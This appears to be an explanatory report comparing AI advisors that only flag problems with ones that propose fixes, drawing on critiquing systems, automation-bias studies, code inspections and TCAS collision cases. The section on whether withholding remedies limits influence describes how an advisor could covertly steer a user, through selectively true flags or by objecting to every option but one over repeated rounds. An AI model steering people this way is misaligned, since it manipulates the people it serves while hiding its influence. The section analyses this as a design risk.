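# AI advisors that flag problems without proposing fixes

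## What a flag-only advisor does and how it differs from one that recommends

An AI advisor examines a person's work, or a decision the person is about to make, and helps them judge it. A flag-only advisor reports that something may be wrong, often with the place and the reason, and leaves the remedy to the person. A recommending advisor also recommends what to do or supplies the corrected work. Some products fall between the two and show a fix later, or only when the user asks for it. Flag-only design is older than language models. The critiquing systems of the 1980s were an early form, and computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious places on medical images, is a familiar current one.

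The choice between an advisor that only flags problems and one that recommends fixes depends on whether people defer less to a flag than to a recommendation, whether flags help them catch errors, whether flags without fixes preserve their skill, and who is accountable for the result. None of these questions has a clear answer without knowing what the advisor displays, because "flagging" can mean anything from a colored triangle to a paragraph of diagnosis.

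### From a flag to an applied fix

Suppose the treasurer of a small festival keeps expenses in a spreadsheet, in rows 2 to 13, with a total underneath. Somebody later inserts a 1,200-euro venue deposit as row 14. The total, now in cell B15, still adds rows 2 to 13 and comes to 18,400 euros. With the deposit it would be 19,600. A checking tool could respond in six ways, each giving the treasurer more help than the one before.

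| How far the advisor goes | What the treasurer sees |
|---|---|
| Something is wrong | "This sheet may contain an error." |
| Where | A mark on cell B15 |
| What and why | "The total in B15 adds rows 2 to 13. Row 14 also holds an amount." |
| Possible remedies | "Extend the total to row 14, or move row 14 out of the list, or label the total 'without deposit'." |
| One remedy | "Change the formula to =SUM(B2:B14)." |
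| The remedy applied | The formula now covers row 14 and the cell shows 19,600 |

A flag-only advisor points out a problem and may diagnose it, but proposes no remedy, while a recommending advisor singles out one remedy or carries it out. An advisor that lists possible remedies falls between the two. It leaves the choice to the user, but it has already come up with the options, so this report does not count it as flag-only.

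Excel has a rule for formulas that omit adjacent cells. Microsoft's *Detect formula errors in Excel* explains that a triangle appears in the corner of the cell, with a menu beside it that starts with a description of the error. Better Solutions' *Formula Omits Adjacent Cells* lists a later menu entry that rewrites the formula to include the whole region. The feature therefore only flags the error until the user opens the menu, where one click applies a fix.

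Engineers have long graded automation in a similar way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for controlling undersea machines remotely. In the levels that appear in *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), which covers software for exploring data, the system offers every option, offers a few, offers one, acts on approval, or acts first and informs the user afterwards. These levels describe the upper half of the table in detail but cover very little of the lower half, because even the lowest level gives the user options.

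In *Corrective Feedback and Teacher Development*, a paper on language teaching, Ellis (2009) separates indicating that a learner has made an error, explaining the nature of the error, and providing the correct form. He calls marking an error without correcting it a "half-way house", because the teacher does part of the job and the student does the rest. In *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, Šekrst and Kovačić (2026) observe that language models' feedback to language learners tends to go straight to the reworded sentence. Building a flag-only advisor on such a model therefore takes some deliberate design.

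### When the diagnosis gives the fix away

A treasurer who knows spreadsheets and reads "the total adds rows 2 to 13; row 14 also holds an amount" can write the new formula in a few seconds, so withholding it only leaves them to type it. Grammar feedback can also make a fix obvious without stating it. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production*, Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2025) divide feedback into an explanation of what is wrong and why, and a suggestion about what to do. The suggestion can be a direct correction (change "eat" to "ate") or a hint (change "eat" to the past tense), but for most readers the hint leaves only one possible word.

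How much a diagnosis gives away depends on both the fault and the reader. Ellis points out that learners can correct themselves only where they already have the knowledge, so someone who has never met the word "ate" gets little from a hint. Teachers seem to adjust for this. In a study that Coyne and colleagues cite, they gave the correction outright for 65.3% of errors that no general rule covers, but for only 36.7% of errors that a rule does cover.

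Withholding the fix matters more when a problem has several possible fixes. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students prescribe from lists that each contained one dangerous drug, using a simulated system whose alerts explained the danger but didn't suggest a substitute. A prescriber who accepts such a warning can drop the drug, lower the dose or choose another drug. The students were told to leave dangerous drugs out, but in 36 instances they appear to have replaced one with something else. Even the spreadsheet problem may have more than one fix. If row 14 is a deposit that the venue will return, the old total was right and only the total's label needs to change.

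Other choices depend on what someone values. Suppose the festival has a grant of 19,000 euros, and the checker reports an overspend of 600 euros once the total includes row 14. That diagnosis is complete, but there are several ways to respond: print fewer programs, pay the performers less, cancel the travel bursaries, or ask the funder for more. Each option affects different people, and arithmetic can't rank them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the general point that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer. An advisor that proposes cutting the bursaries goes beyond finding a fault and takes a position on the treasurer's or the committee's priorities. If the case for stopping at the flag is strong anywhere, it should be strong here, and it should be weakest for the omitted row.

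### Remedy, verdict and explanation

Discussions of restrained AI often fail to distinguish three things that a designer can withhold separately. A remedy is a change that would deal with the problem. A verdict is an overall judgement, such as accept or reject. An explanation gives the reasons.

"Do not submit this budget" gives a verdict without an explanation or a remedy. "The total leaves out row 14" explains a problem but leaves the treasurer to decide whether a draft budget can go out with a 1,200-euro gap. A warning triangle alone gives no verdict, explanation or remedy. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experimental design for people reporting illegal content online, in which an "evaluative" interface sets out considerations for and against and leaves the conclusion to the user. The study compares this interface with more conventional explained AI and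 with unaided reporting.

If an experiment finds that people think more for themselves when the AI's verdict is hidden, the same may be true when its proposed fix is hidden, but someone would have to test that separately.

### How tools err and how people respond

A false alarm is a flag on something that has no fault. In a help-forum thread titled *Excel "formula omits adjacent cells"*, one user had left cells out of a sum on purpose, got the warning anyway, and wondered what they had done wrong. A miss is a real fault that the advisor doesn't flag, as when the checker shows nothing on the festival's total.

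Two rates summarize these errors. Sensitivity is the share of real faults that the tool flags, so a checker that marks 8 of 10 faulty formulas has a sensitivity of 80%. Specificity is the share of sound items that it leaves unmarked, so if the checker leaves 891 of 990 sound formulas unmarked, its specificity is 90%. When faults are rare, even a fairly specific tool produces mostly false alarms. If those 1,000 formulas are in one workbook, the checker raises 107 flags, 8 real and 99 false, so only about 7% of the flags point to a fault. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rates for breast screening, where about 1% of the women have cancer and about 7% of those with a positive mammogram do.

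A sensitivity figure without a specificity figure can therefore mislead. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewers. The best single system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Litvak did not measure false positives, so a reviewer that objected to every sentence would have scored very well on this test. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI flags on American food-assistance payments, assumes that 80% of flags correspond to actual errors, a much higher share than 7%, but does not measure this.

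Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on whatever one sees first. A treasurer who reads "cut the bursaries" before thinking about the overspend tends to start from the bursaries. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself, as when the treasurer signs off the budget because no warning triangle appeared. Following the standard definition, Lyell and colleagues divide it into omission errors, where people overlook a problem because no alert came, and commission errors, where people go along with a wrong alert. In their experiment, students withheld a safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios when a false alert flagged it, compared with 7.4% when they worked without an alert system.

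Overreliance is accepting wrong AI advice, as when the treasurer extends the total to row 14 although the venue has already returned the deposit. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice, for example when the treasurer has seen five false alarms and dismisses the sixth flag, which is correct. The same group can do both. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right.

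Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after a period of working with assistance. An example is a treasurer who has clicked "update formula" for three years and can no longer find an omitted row by eye. A related problem is never acquiring the skill. Šekrst and Kovačić cite an OECD report in which students using general-purpose AI tools produced better work but did worse in later exams.

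### Four outcomes of taking or refusing advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can take it or refuse it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses plain names for the four combinations.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person takes it** | Correct adherence: the treasurer acts on a flag about a real omission | Detrimental adherence: the treasurer "repairs" a total that was correct |
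| **The person refuses it** | Detrimental override: the treasurer dismisses a flag about a real omission | Corrective override: the treasurer dismisses a false alarm |

Detrimental adherence is overreliance and detrimental override is underreliance. The four categories are kept separate because a single score can hide which of them changed. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that drew on photographs and specifications. Some participants could see whether the photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed. People followed the advice more when they could see that the assessments agreed, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether they agreed or not. They took more good advice and more bad advice, and got no better at telling the two apart.

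The four boxes leave out what the person thought beforehand. If the treasurer had already spotted the omission, acting on the flag doesn't show that the flag helped. Many researchers therefore record a first answer, show the advice, and record a final answer. Using a method from earlier work, von Felten and colleagues count only the cases where the first answer and the advice conflict. They measure how often people who began wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who began right rejected wrong advice. A perfect user scores 1 on both. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. They also found that 20 of the 22 used novices, mostly lay people or crowd workers, so it is less certain what these measures show about professionals.

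This scheme doesn't quite fit flags, because someone who accepts a flag still has to make the repair, while accepting a recommendation usually settles the matter. The treasurer can agree that B15 is wrong and then type a formula that counts row 13 twice. Similarly, human reviewers in the food-assistance simulation sometimes fail to confirm or correct an error that the AI has rightly flagged. A fair comparison of the two designs therefore has to include the finished work as well as whether people agreed with the advisor. When the choice depends on values, as with the 600-euro overspend, the scheme's categories of "right" and "wrong" may not apply.

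### Silence as advice

A flagging tool also has an effect where it shows no flag. Lyell and colleagues measured how often students missed the dangerous drug on each list. With no alert system they missed it in 49.1% of scenarios. With a correct alert the figure fell to 8.3%. When the system was running but gave no alert on the dangerous drug, it rose to 77.8%, well above the rate for students with no help, even though the instructions had warned that alerts were occasionally wrong and that students should always double-check. (The system also raised a false alarm on a safe drug in those scenarios, which may have drawn some attention away, so silence may not account for the whole rise.)

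Human-factors researchers have separate words for the two responses. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014) call acting on an alert "compliance" and not acting when there is no alert "reliance". This is a narrower meaning of "reliance" than the one used above. They found that the share of genuine alerts affected both. A tool with many false alarms can therefore change how people respond when it flags nothing, as well as when it flags a problem.

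It is often reasonable to infer that an unmarked cell is sound, because a checker that catches most faults makes this more likely. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) used a formal model to show that rational updating of beliefs can produce this response. It then found that, among 5,271 participants, warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones seem more accurate. A participant in *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a study of a web tool that highlights fallacious passages, raised the same worry about text without highlights.

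A problem the advisor fails to flag is also harder to catch than a wrong flag, because the treasurer can check a flag on B15 by looking there. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI-drafted legal documents, where nothing on the page points to a missing authority and a reviewer can find the gap only by redoing the work. The AI reviewers in Litvak's test also had trouble noticing missing information. The seven planted errors that every system missed were all deletions from the papers.

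How people interpret an advisor's silence depends partly on what they know about the reason for it. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied an AI that openly advised on only some of a series of financial decisions. Compared with constant advice, this made people who considered themselves expert more willing to accept the advice it gave, and tended to make people less confident in their expertise less willing. A spreadsheet checker usually gives no reason for leaving a cell unmarked. It may have tested the formula and found it sound, or it may have no rule for that kind of fault. Pennycook and colleagues found that marking some true headlines as verified removed the effect on unmarked ones, and a checker could likewise show which cells it has tested. Excel's triangles mark only suspected errors, and the notice that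 its rules do not guarantee an error-free worksheet is on a help page.

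## The case for flagging only

The arguments for flagging problems without proposing fixes took shape in the 1980s among researchers building expert systems for doctors and engineers. An expert system took in a description of a problem and returned a solution, while a critiquing system also took in the user's own solution and returned comments on it.

### Programs that comment on a plan

Perry Miller, who worked in Yale's anesthesiology department, built the best-known early example. *ATTENDING* (1983) describes a program that reviews a physician's plan for anesthetizing a patient. The program breaks the plan into goals and subgoals, compares the risks and benefits of each choice with those of the alternatives, and writes up the result in readable prose. In *Medical Plan-Analysis* (1983), Miller objected that programs that simulate a physician's decision tell physicians how to practice medicine.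 He expected commenting on a physician's plan to have social, medical and medicolegal advantages, the last of which depends on who is responsible for the decision.

Physicians who used ONCOCIN, a program that recommended cancer treatments, felt the irritation Miller had in mind. According to *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a review for the Canadian defence research agency, their most frequent complaint was that they had to keep overriding the program's suggestions, often when their own plan differed only slightly. ONCOCIN's developers, Langlotz and Shortliffe, reversed the order so that the physician entered a plan first and the program commented only if it found a significant difference.

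Kitchen and software design provided another reason to prefer comments. In *Embedding critics in design environments*, Fischer, Nakakoji and colleagues (1993) pointed out that a design problem changes while people work on it, and that no single person knows everything relevant. For example, a kitchen designer knows the building code, while the homeowner knows how they cook. A program with only some of this knowledge can't produce the right kitchen, but it can still detect a bad one. Their kitchen program checked floor plans against only 24 general rules, and in an early study it helped both amateurs and professionals. A later version added rules for particular clients, such as placing the dishwasher to the left of the sink for a left-handed cook.

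Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, argued more generally that a critic is useful even with partial knowledge, and that where experts disagree it can assess a plan against several schools of thought without choosing between them. A simulation by Kuilboer and colleagues, described by Irandoust, offers some evidence on partial knowledge. Human reviewers commented on general practitioners' handling of 87 visits, working from incomplete information. They asked for more information 90 times, and the doctors supplied it for 64% of the requests. Afterwards 74% of the comments stood unchanged, which is encouraging, but the rest needed changing and the reviewers added 15 new ones. Software may also be worse than people at working around missing information.

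Some of this reasoning is out of date. A 1980s critic often stopped at comments because it could do nothing more, whereas a current language model can usually write a new formula as easily as it can identify a problem in the old one. It may still lack knowledge of the situation, such as whether the venue will return the festival's deposit, and in those cases the argument from partial knowledge is still strong. Hagglund also described critics that only comment even when they could produce a solution, so that the user keeps control of the decision. These are flag-only advisors in the strict sense, and defending them requires an argument that doesn't depend on the machine's limits.

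Barry Silverman's work supplies part of one. Silverman and Wenig (1993), in *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems*, sort the facts and steps relevant to a task, which they call cues, into four groups:

- A: irrelevant cues that the expert is attending to
- B: necessary cues that the expert is attending to
- C: necessary cues that the expert could use but is neglecting
- D: necessary cues that the expert doesn't know about or can't use

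An expert who gets an answer wrong may have relied on something irrelevant, overlooked something they know, or lacked knowledge the task requires. A critique is the right tool for an oversight because a reminder is enough, but missing knowledge has to be taught on the spot. For example, a mark on cell B15 will probably solve the problem for a treasurer who understands sums but forgot to check the range. It won't help much if the treasurer has never heard that the funder excludes refundable deposits. The case for flagging only therefore applies to competent people who make slips.

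### Most of these critics also made suggestions

Not everyone in this tradition supported withholding fixes. Hagglund's own definition of a critiquing system includes suggesting improvements and indicating alternatives. ATTENDING's critiques included other approaches that might be reasonable, according to Rennels and Miller (1988) in *Artificial intelligence research in anesthesia and intensive care*. Fischer's LISP-CRITIC proposed rewritten code. Robbins (1998), in *Design critiquing systems*, went further. He complained that earlier definitions stopped at informing the designer of a problem, and he wanted critics to help carry out the improvement. The software-design tool he describes had a button for fixing a class that inherited from two others, which Java doesn't allow.

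Silverman used the word "critic" very broadly. According to Robbins, Silverman's survey of the field counted debuggers and code optimizers as critics because they too evaluate a person's work. An optimizer that rewrites a program is nearly the opposite of a flag-only advisor. HELP, a hospital system that Hagglund mentions as a variant, was closer to the flag-only design. It monitored treatment decisions and raised an alert when it detected a contraindication, much like the prescribing alerts in Lyell and colleagues' experiment.

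A critic that never states a remedy can still reveal one, depending on how it finds faults. Irandoust distinguishes two methods. A differential critic works out its own solution, compares it with the user's, and reports the differences. An analytical critic checks the user's work against rules and constraints without producing a solution of its own. If a differential critic objects to a physician's choice of drug, then the dose, then the timing, the physician can reconstruct the program's plan from the objections. Robbins observed that this kind of critic may lead users to make their work more like the system's. An analytical critic steers users away from known problems without steering them toward a particular solution, so it is a much better model for an advisor meant to leave the remedy to the user.

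One early result counts against making suggestions. Fischer and colleagues report that users of FRAMER, a critic for window layouts, often didn't understand why its advice would help, and that those users tended to follow it whether or not it suited their case. This is now called overreliance. But the developers concluded that critics should give access to the arguments for and against a suggestion, not that they should stop making suggestions.

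### What the evaluations found

The best evidence from this period comes from blood banks. Before a transfusion, a technologist must work out which antibodies a patient's blood contains by ruling candidates out from a pattern of test reactions, and it is easy to rule out the wrong one. Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and their colleagues built the Antibody Identification Assistant, or AIDA, which monitored technologists' work and alerted them when something looked wrong. According to Irandoust's description, it checked for five things: wrong steps, missed steps, an incomplete procedure, an answer that didn't fit the data, and an answer that was improbable to begin with, such as the antibody anti-E on its own in an Rh-negative patient, which is very rare.

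*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared technologists who used the critic with a control group who had no decision support. Across four cases, the critic's users misdiagnosed significantly less often (p < 0.000005). The study also included a case that the program's knowledge did not fully cover, and the critic's users tended to do better than the control group on that case too. A trend on one case is weak evidence, but it is interesting because a program with incomplete knowledge could easily have made its users less accurate. A longer account, *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*, followed in 1999.

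*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a second experiment, a pilot study with 32 certified technologists. (The date is that of the online edition. Irandoust discussed the experiment in 2006.) It compared a version of the computer system that completed subtasks on request with one that criticized the technologists' work as they did the whole analysis themselves. Errors were 29 percent higher with the version that completed subtasks.

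Irandoust reports that the two versions produced no statistically detectable difference in outcome errors on cases that the computer's knowledge covered. The 29% increase came from a case where that knowledge fell short. The critic's advantage was therefore mainly that it limited the damage when the computer was wrong. The computer's mistakes affected technologists at every level of competence, though probably for different reasons. Some didn't know the computer's strategy well enough to see that it didn't apply. Others knew a similar strategy and may have misjudged what the computer was doing. Those whose knowledge matched the computer's may have relied on it too much.

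This evidence supports flagging only less strongly than it first appears to. The two versions differed in who did the analysis, and automating a subtask is very different from proposing a fix to work the technologist has already finished. A third version, in which the technologist did the analysis and the critic then named the correct antibody, would have isolated the effect of withholding the remedy. Guerlain and colleagues explain the result by arguing that people who do the task themselves have a basis for judging the computer's reasoning, but that would also be true in the third version.

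The San Francisco Water Department's critiquing system is a less clear-cut case. Shepherd (1998), in *Knowledge-based expert systems*, compared the critiquing approach with the conventional one, in which the system produces the plan. As Irandoust describes it, the department's system commented on an operator's plan for running the water supply and could also propose alternatives. Its developers thought this arrangement useful for subjective decisions, where several approaches and answers are valid. The festival's overspend is such a decision. But this judgment comes from the people who built the system, and the system also made proposals, so at most it supports letting the user go first.

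### The rule that reviewers raise issues and don't solve them

Software engineers placed a similar restriction on human reviewers. In the 1970s Michael Fagan of IBM introduced inspections, in which a small team reads through a design or program to find errors before testing begins. His 1976 paper, *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development*, limits the meeting to finding errors. The team follows a question until it recognizes an error, the moderator records the error's type and severity, and the team moves on. The author makes the repairs afterwards and the moderator checks them. Daniel Freedman and Gerald Weinberg, in their *Handbook of Walkthroughs, Inspections, and Technical Reviews*, summarize this as a maxim: raise issues, don't resolve them.

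The most obvious reason is time. Fagan thought teams became noticeably worse at finding errors after about two hours, and an argument over how to repair one error can easily take up half of that while the rest of the program goes unread. Programmers also enjoy solving problems, and a reviewer who has started designing a repair has stopped looking for faults. The program's author usually knows constraints that the reviewers don't, and will have to live with the result. A repair that five people improvise in a meeting hasn't been inspected, and it may be worse than one the author works out the next morning.

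As an exception, Fagan let the team note a solution if it was obvious, as long as nobody went looking for one. The same treatment seems sensible for the omitted row 14.

The case for the rule is somewhat different when the advisor is an AI. The argument from time mostly fails, since a language model can draft a repair in seconds without holding up a meeting. The author's knowledge of the constraints matters as much as ever. The argument from attention still applies, but now to the reader's attention. A treasurer who is checking a proposed formula for B15 isn't scanning the rest of the sheet, and a long report with a repair under each fault encourages the treasurer to work through the repairs and then stop.

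### Reasoning backward from an answer and forward from a problem

The modern case for flagging only is mainly about what the user does after the advice arrives. Suppose the advisor responds to the festival's 600-euro overspend by recommending a cut to the travel bursaries. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. The treasurer sees an answer first and anchors on it.
2. The task changes. It was "what should we do about the overspend?" and it becomes "is anything wrong with cutting the bursaries?"
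3. The treasurer looks for information that bears on the bursaries, such as how many people applied last year. If the advisor has explained itself, most of the reasons on the screen favor the cut.
4. Other responses, like asking the funder for more, come up only if the bursaries turn out to be a bad idea. If the cut looks acceptable, the search ends there.

A treasurer who is given a proposed fix reasons backward, from the conclusion to the grounds for it. If the advisor flags only that "spending exceeds the grant by 600 euros", the treasurer has to reason forward by working out where the money went, thinking of possible responses, comparing them, and picking one. This takes longer, but its defenders think it draws on more of what the treasurer knows, and that the treasurer will understand the choice well enough to defend it to the committee.

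Irandoust's review describes an older version of this worry. People who use an advice-giving system must monitor, and when necessary overrule, a machine they presume to be more competent than they are, which is hard even for an expert. People who use a critic don't have to do this, because the solution under review is their own.

This argument is plausible, but a flag also gives the user an answer, about what is wrong rather than how to fix it. A treasurer who reads "The total leaves out row 14" may never ask whether row 14 belongs in the total. If the diagnosis is wrong, the treasurer can reason carefully from it and still reach the wrong fix. A flag that contains less detail carries less of this risk, but a warning triangle with no text gives the treasurer very little to reason from.

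Experts may not reason forward. Irandoust cites psychologist Gary Klein's research on decisions under time pressure, in which experienced people quickly settled on one workable course of action and then tested it by imagining how it would play out. A critic suits such people because it gives them a second opinion on a plan they already have. But they can also use their skill to defend the plan. Klaczynski and colleagues, whom Irandoust also cites, found that people accept information that supports their beliefs with little scrutiny and analyze threatening information in depth, sometimes in order to refute it. In Kuilboer's simulation, some doctors strongly disagreed with a comment even though they could see it was relevant, and a flag with no remedy would give such people no better plan to adopt.

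The argument also conflates two design choices, having the person go first and leaving out the fix. ATTENDING and AIDA had people reason for themselves by making them go first, but an advisor can do that and still propose a fix at the end. A flag-only advisor can also raise its flag before the person has thought about anything. Experiments that compare flags with recommendations directly could test whether leaving out the remedy makes a difference of its own.

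### Evaluative AI

Tim Miller, a computer scientist unconnected with ATTENDING, made the best-known recent proposal along these lines. In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he argues that adding explanations to recommendations hasn't solved the problem of people trusting AI too much or too little, because the explanation still concerns the machine's answer. In his alternative, "evaluative AI", the user considers a hypothesis or an option, and the system supplies the evidence for and against it without first giving an answer. The user can then do the same with another option.

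An evaluative system shares the flag-only advisor's main restriction, since neither recommends an option, but it provides more information. If the treasurer is thinking about printing fewer programs, an evaluative system might report one fact in favor, that last year's festival threw away 200 copies, and one against, that two advertisers have paid for a minimum print run. A flag-only advisor would report the overspend and perhaps, once the treasurer had changed the print run, the breach of the advertisers' contracts. It would not mention the 200 wasted copies, because they aren't a fault in the new plan.

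Evidence that evaluative AI works wouldn't necessarily support flagging only, because an evaluative system helps people compare remedies, which a flag-only advisor leaves entirely to them. An evaluative system may also bring up remedies the user hasn't considered, which would put it partway between flagging problems and proposing fixes.

The idea has a precursor in an investment adviser by Vahidov and Elrod, which Irandoust describes. It has two software agents, an "angel" that defends the user's portfolio and a "devil" that attacks it. In the example, the user has put 85% of the money into shares. The devil objects that the portfolio is high-risk and that the user can't afford such a risk. The angel replies that a high return requires it. Without the angel, the system would be close to a flag-only advisor. Vahidov and Elrod expected more negative critique to make people pessimistic and send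 them looking for alternatives, and more positive critique to make them readier to accept what they have. If they are right, an advisor that only reports problems pushes people toward changing their plan, even when the plan is fine.

### Does withholding the remedy limit the advisor's influence?

Another argument concerns the advisor's power over outcomes. An advisor that chooses which fixes to propose can push outcomes in a direction its user wouldn't want, whether because of a bias in its training, a commercial interest of its maker, or aims of its own. An advisor that can only flag problems has fewer ways to do this. For example, it can report the overspend to the treasurer but can't suggest cutting the bursaries.

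An advisor that can only flag problems has far less room to steer someone toward a particular decision than one that can also propose fixes. Suppose a treasurer's budget has ten doubtful lines, each with four possible remedies. An advisor that can only mark a line or leave it unmarked has 2^10 = 1,024 possible reports. One that can stay silent or name one of the four remedies for each line has 5^10, or nearly 9.8 million. But 1,024 possible reports still give the flag-only advisor a lot of room to steer the treasurer, and a written diagnosis adds more, because there are many true ways to describe the same line.

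The first weakness is that the advisor can steer a decision by choosing which problems to flag. Suppose it favors cutting the bursaries. It can flag that bursaries have risen 40% since last year and omit that performers' fees have risen 60%. The flag is true and recommends nothing, but the treasurer concludes from it that the bursaries should be cut and regards the conclusion as their own. This may be harder to notice than an open recommendation, which shows the committee which option the advisor favors.

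This kind of steering can happen without bad intent, because somebody has to decide what counts as a problem. Fischer and colleagues found that JANUS, an earlier system for critiquing kitchen designs, often gave irrelevant advice because the only goal built into it was a "good" kitchen by accepted standards. A household that wanted something else would have received repeated objections pushing its plan back toward the standard kitchen. Their later system let designers group the rules by perspective and look at the same floor plan from several perspectives. This lets users see and change the standard behind each objection, though it doesn't remove the influence.

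Repeated consultation is a more serious problem for the argument. If the treasurer consults the advisor about each option in turn, the advisor can steer the choice. The treasurer proposes printing fewer programs, and the advisor points out the advertisers' contracts. It responds to lower fees by saying that two performers may withdraw, and to asking the funder by saying that the deadline has passed. Then the treasurer proposes cutting the bursaries, and the advisor has no comment. By objecting to only three of the four options, the advisor has picked the remedy as surely as if it had recommended one. An advisor that is free to decide when to object can do this with any short list of options, as long as each has some drawback it can truthfully mention, and most options do.

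Flagging problems without proposing fixes limits an advisor's influence in a single round, but the limit weakens with every further round. It holds up better when the advisor has little discretion, as when it applies a fixed, published list of checks to every line and every option and records the checks that found nothing. Excel's rule about adjacent cells leaves little discretion, whereas a language model that reads a whole budget and chooses which problems to mention has a lot, even if it never proposes a fix.

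## The case for proposing a fix

A flag is only useful if someone can turn it into a repair, which is often harder than finding the fault. The case for advisors that propose fixes is strongest when time is very short, when whoever raises the flag bears none of the burden of the repair, when the user can test a proposed fix, and when the user wouldn't know how to make one.

### Time: collision warnings in the cockpit

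Aviation has used both designs for decades. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out which ones may come too close. The simpler version, TCAS I, issues only traffic advisories, in which a voice announces "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol changes on a display. TCAS II does the same, but if the threat grows it also issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend". American rules require TCAS I on turbine-powered passenger aircraft with 11 to 30 seats and TCAS II on larger airliners, according to a booklet by the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

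Both alerts depend mainly on tau, an estimate of the time left before the two aircraft are closest. Tau is the distance between them divided by their closing speed. For two airliners 12 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, tau is 12 ÷ 900 × 3,600 = 48 seconds. At cruising height, the threshold is 48 seconds for a traffic advisory and 35 seconds for a resolution advisory, so the pilots have 13 seconds between the flag and the instruction.

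TCAS II chooses the instruction by projecting the other aircraft's path, modeling both a climb and a descent for its own aircraft, and comparing the vertical separation each would give. It then picks the least disruptive maneuver that gives enough separation, assuming the pilot will start it within five seconds. Few crews could make these calculations themselves in the time available.

An instruction also solves a problem that a more detailed flag can't. If two crews at the same height see each other and both decide to climb, each decision is sensible but the aircraft could still collide. TCAS II units prevent this by exchanging messages. The first unit to select "up" restricts the other to "down", and if both select the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. The tie-break can be arbitrary because it only has to make the two crews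 do different things. Traffic advisories aren't coordinated this way, so the FAA tells pilots to look for the other aircraft and not to leave their assigned path based on a traffic advisory alone.

On January 29, 2025, PSA Airlines flight 5342 collided with an Army helicopter near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. According to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US accident investigators' final report, the plane was about 450 feet above the ground when its collision avoidance system, TCAS II, announced "Traffic, traffic" nineteen seconds before the collision. During descent, TCAS II blocks resolution advisories, which tell pilots how to maneuver, below 900 feet, so at that height it can only flag a problem. Both pilots were busy with the approach, the helicopter was hard to pick out against the city lights, and the airline had trained its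 crews not to maneuver on a traffic advisory alone.

The collision had many causes, including a helicopter route that ran beneath the approach path. But the NTSB thought the crew would probably have followed an instruction, and that this might have prevented the collision. When the NTSB simulated the accident with a newer system, ACAS Xa, allowing instructions down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90%.

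A defender of flagging could answer that this was a poor flag, because it came late and its spoken part gave no direction. In another NTSB simulation, a system with more detailed alerts would have announced "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" 59 seconds before the collision. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) describes the altitude limits that blocked the instructions as a tradeoff to reduce nuisance alerts. When engineers set the limits, aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger instructions in aircraft about to land. Modern transponders can report that an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody adjusted the limits. Still, an unnecessary "Climb, climb" can break off a landing, whereas the crew can deal with an unnecessary "Traffic, traffic" at a glance, so an advisor that recommends actions needs to be right more often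 than one that only flags problems.

#### When two instructions conflict

Instructions can also contradict each other. On July 1, 2002, a Tupolev carrying passengers to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling the traffic from two workstations. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the last minute:

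| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

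The Boeing's captain followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The Tupolev's crew had a flag two and a half minutes before the collision, when they noticed the other aircraft on their display. But they had no clear rule about which instruction to follow. Their operations manual treated air traffic control as the more important authority, while the Boeing operator's manual put TCAS first. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) lists incomplete and partly contradictory regulations among the causes.

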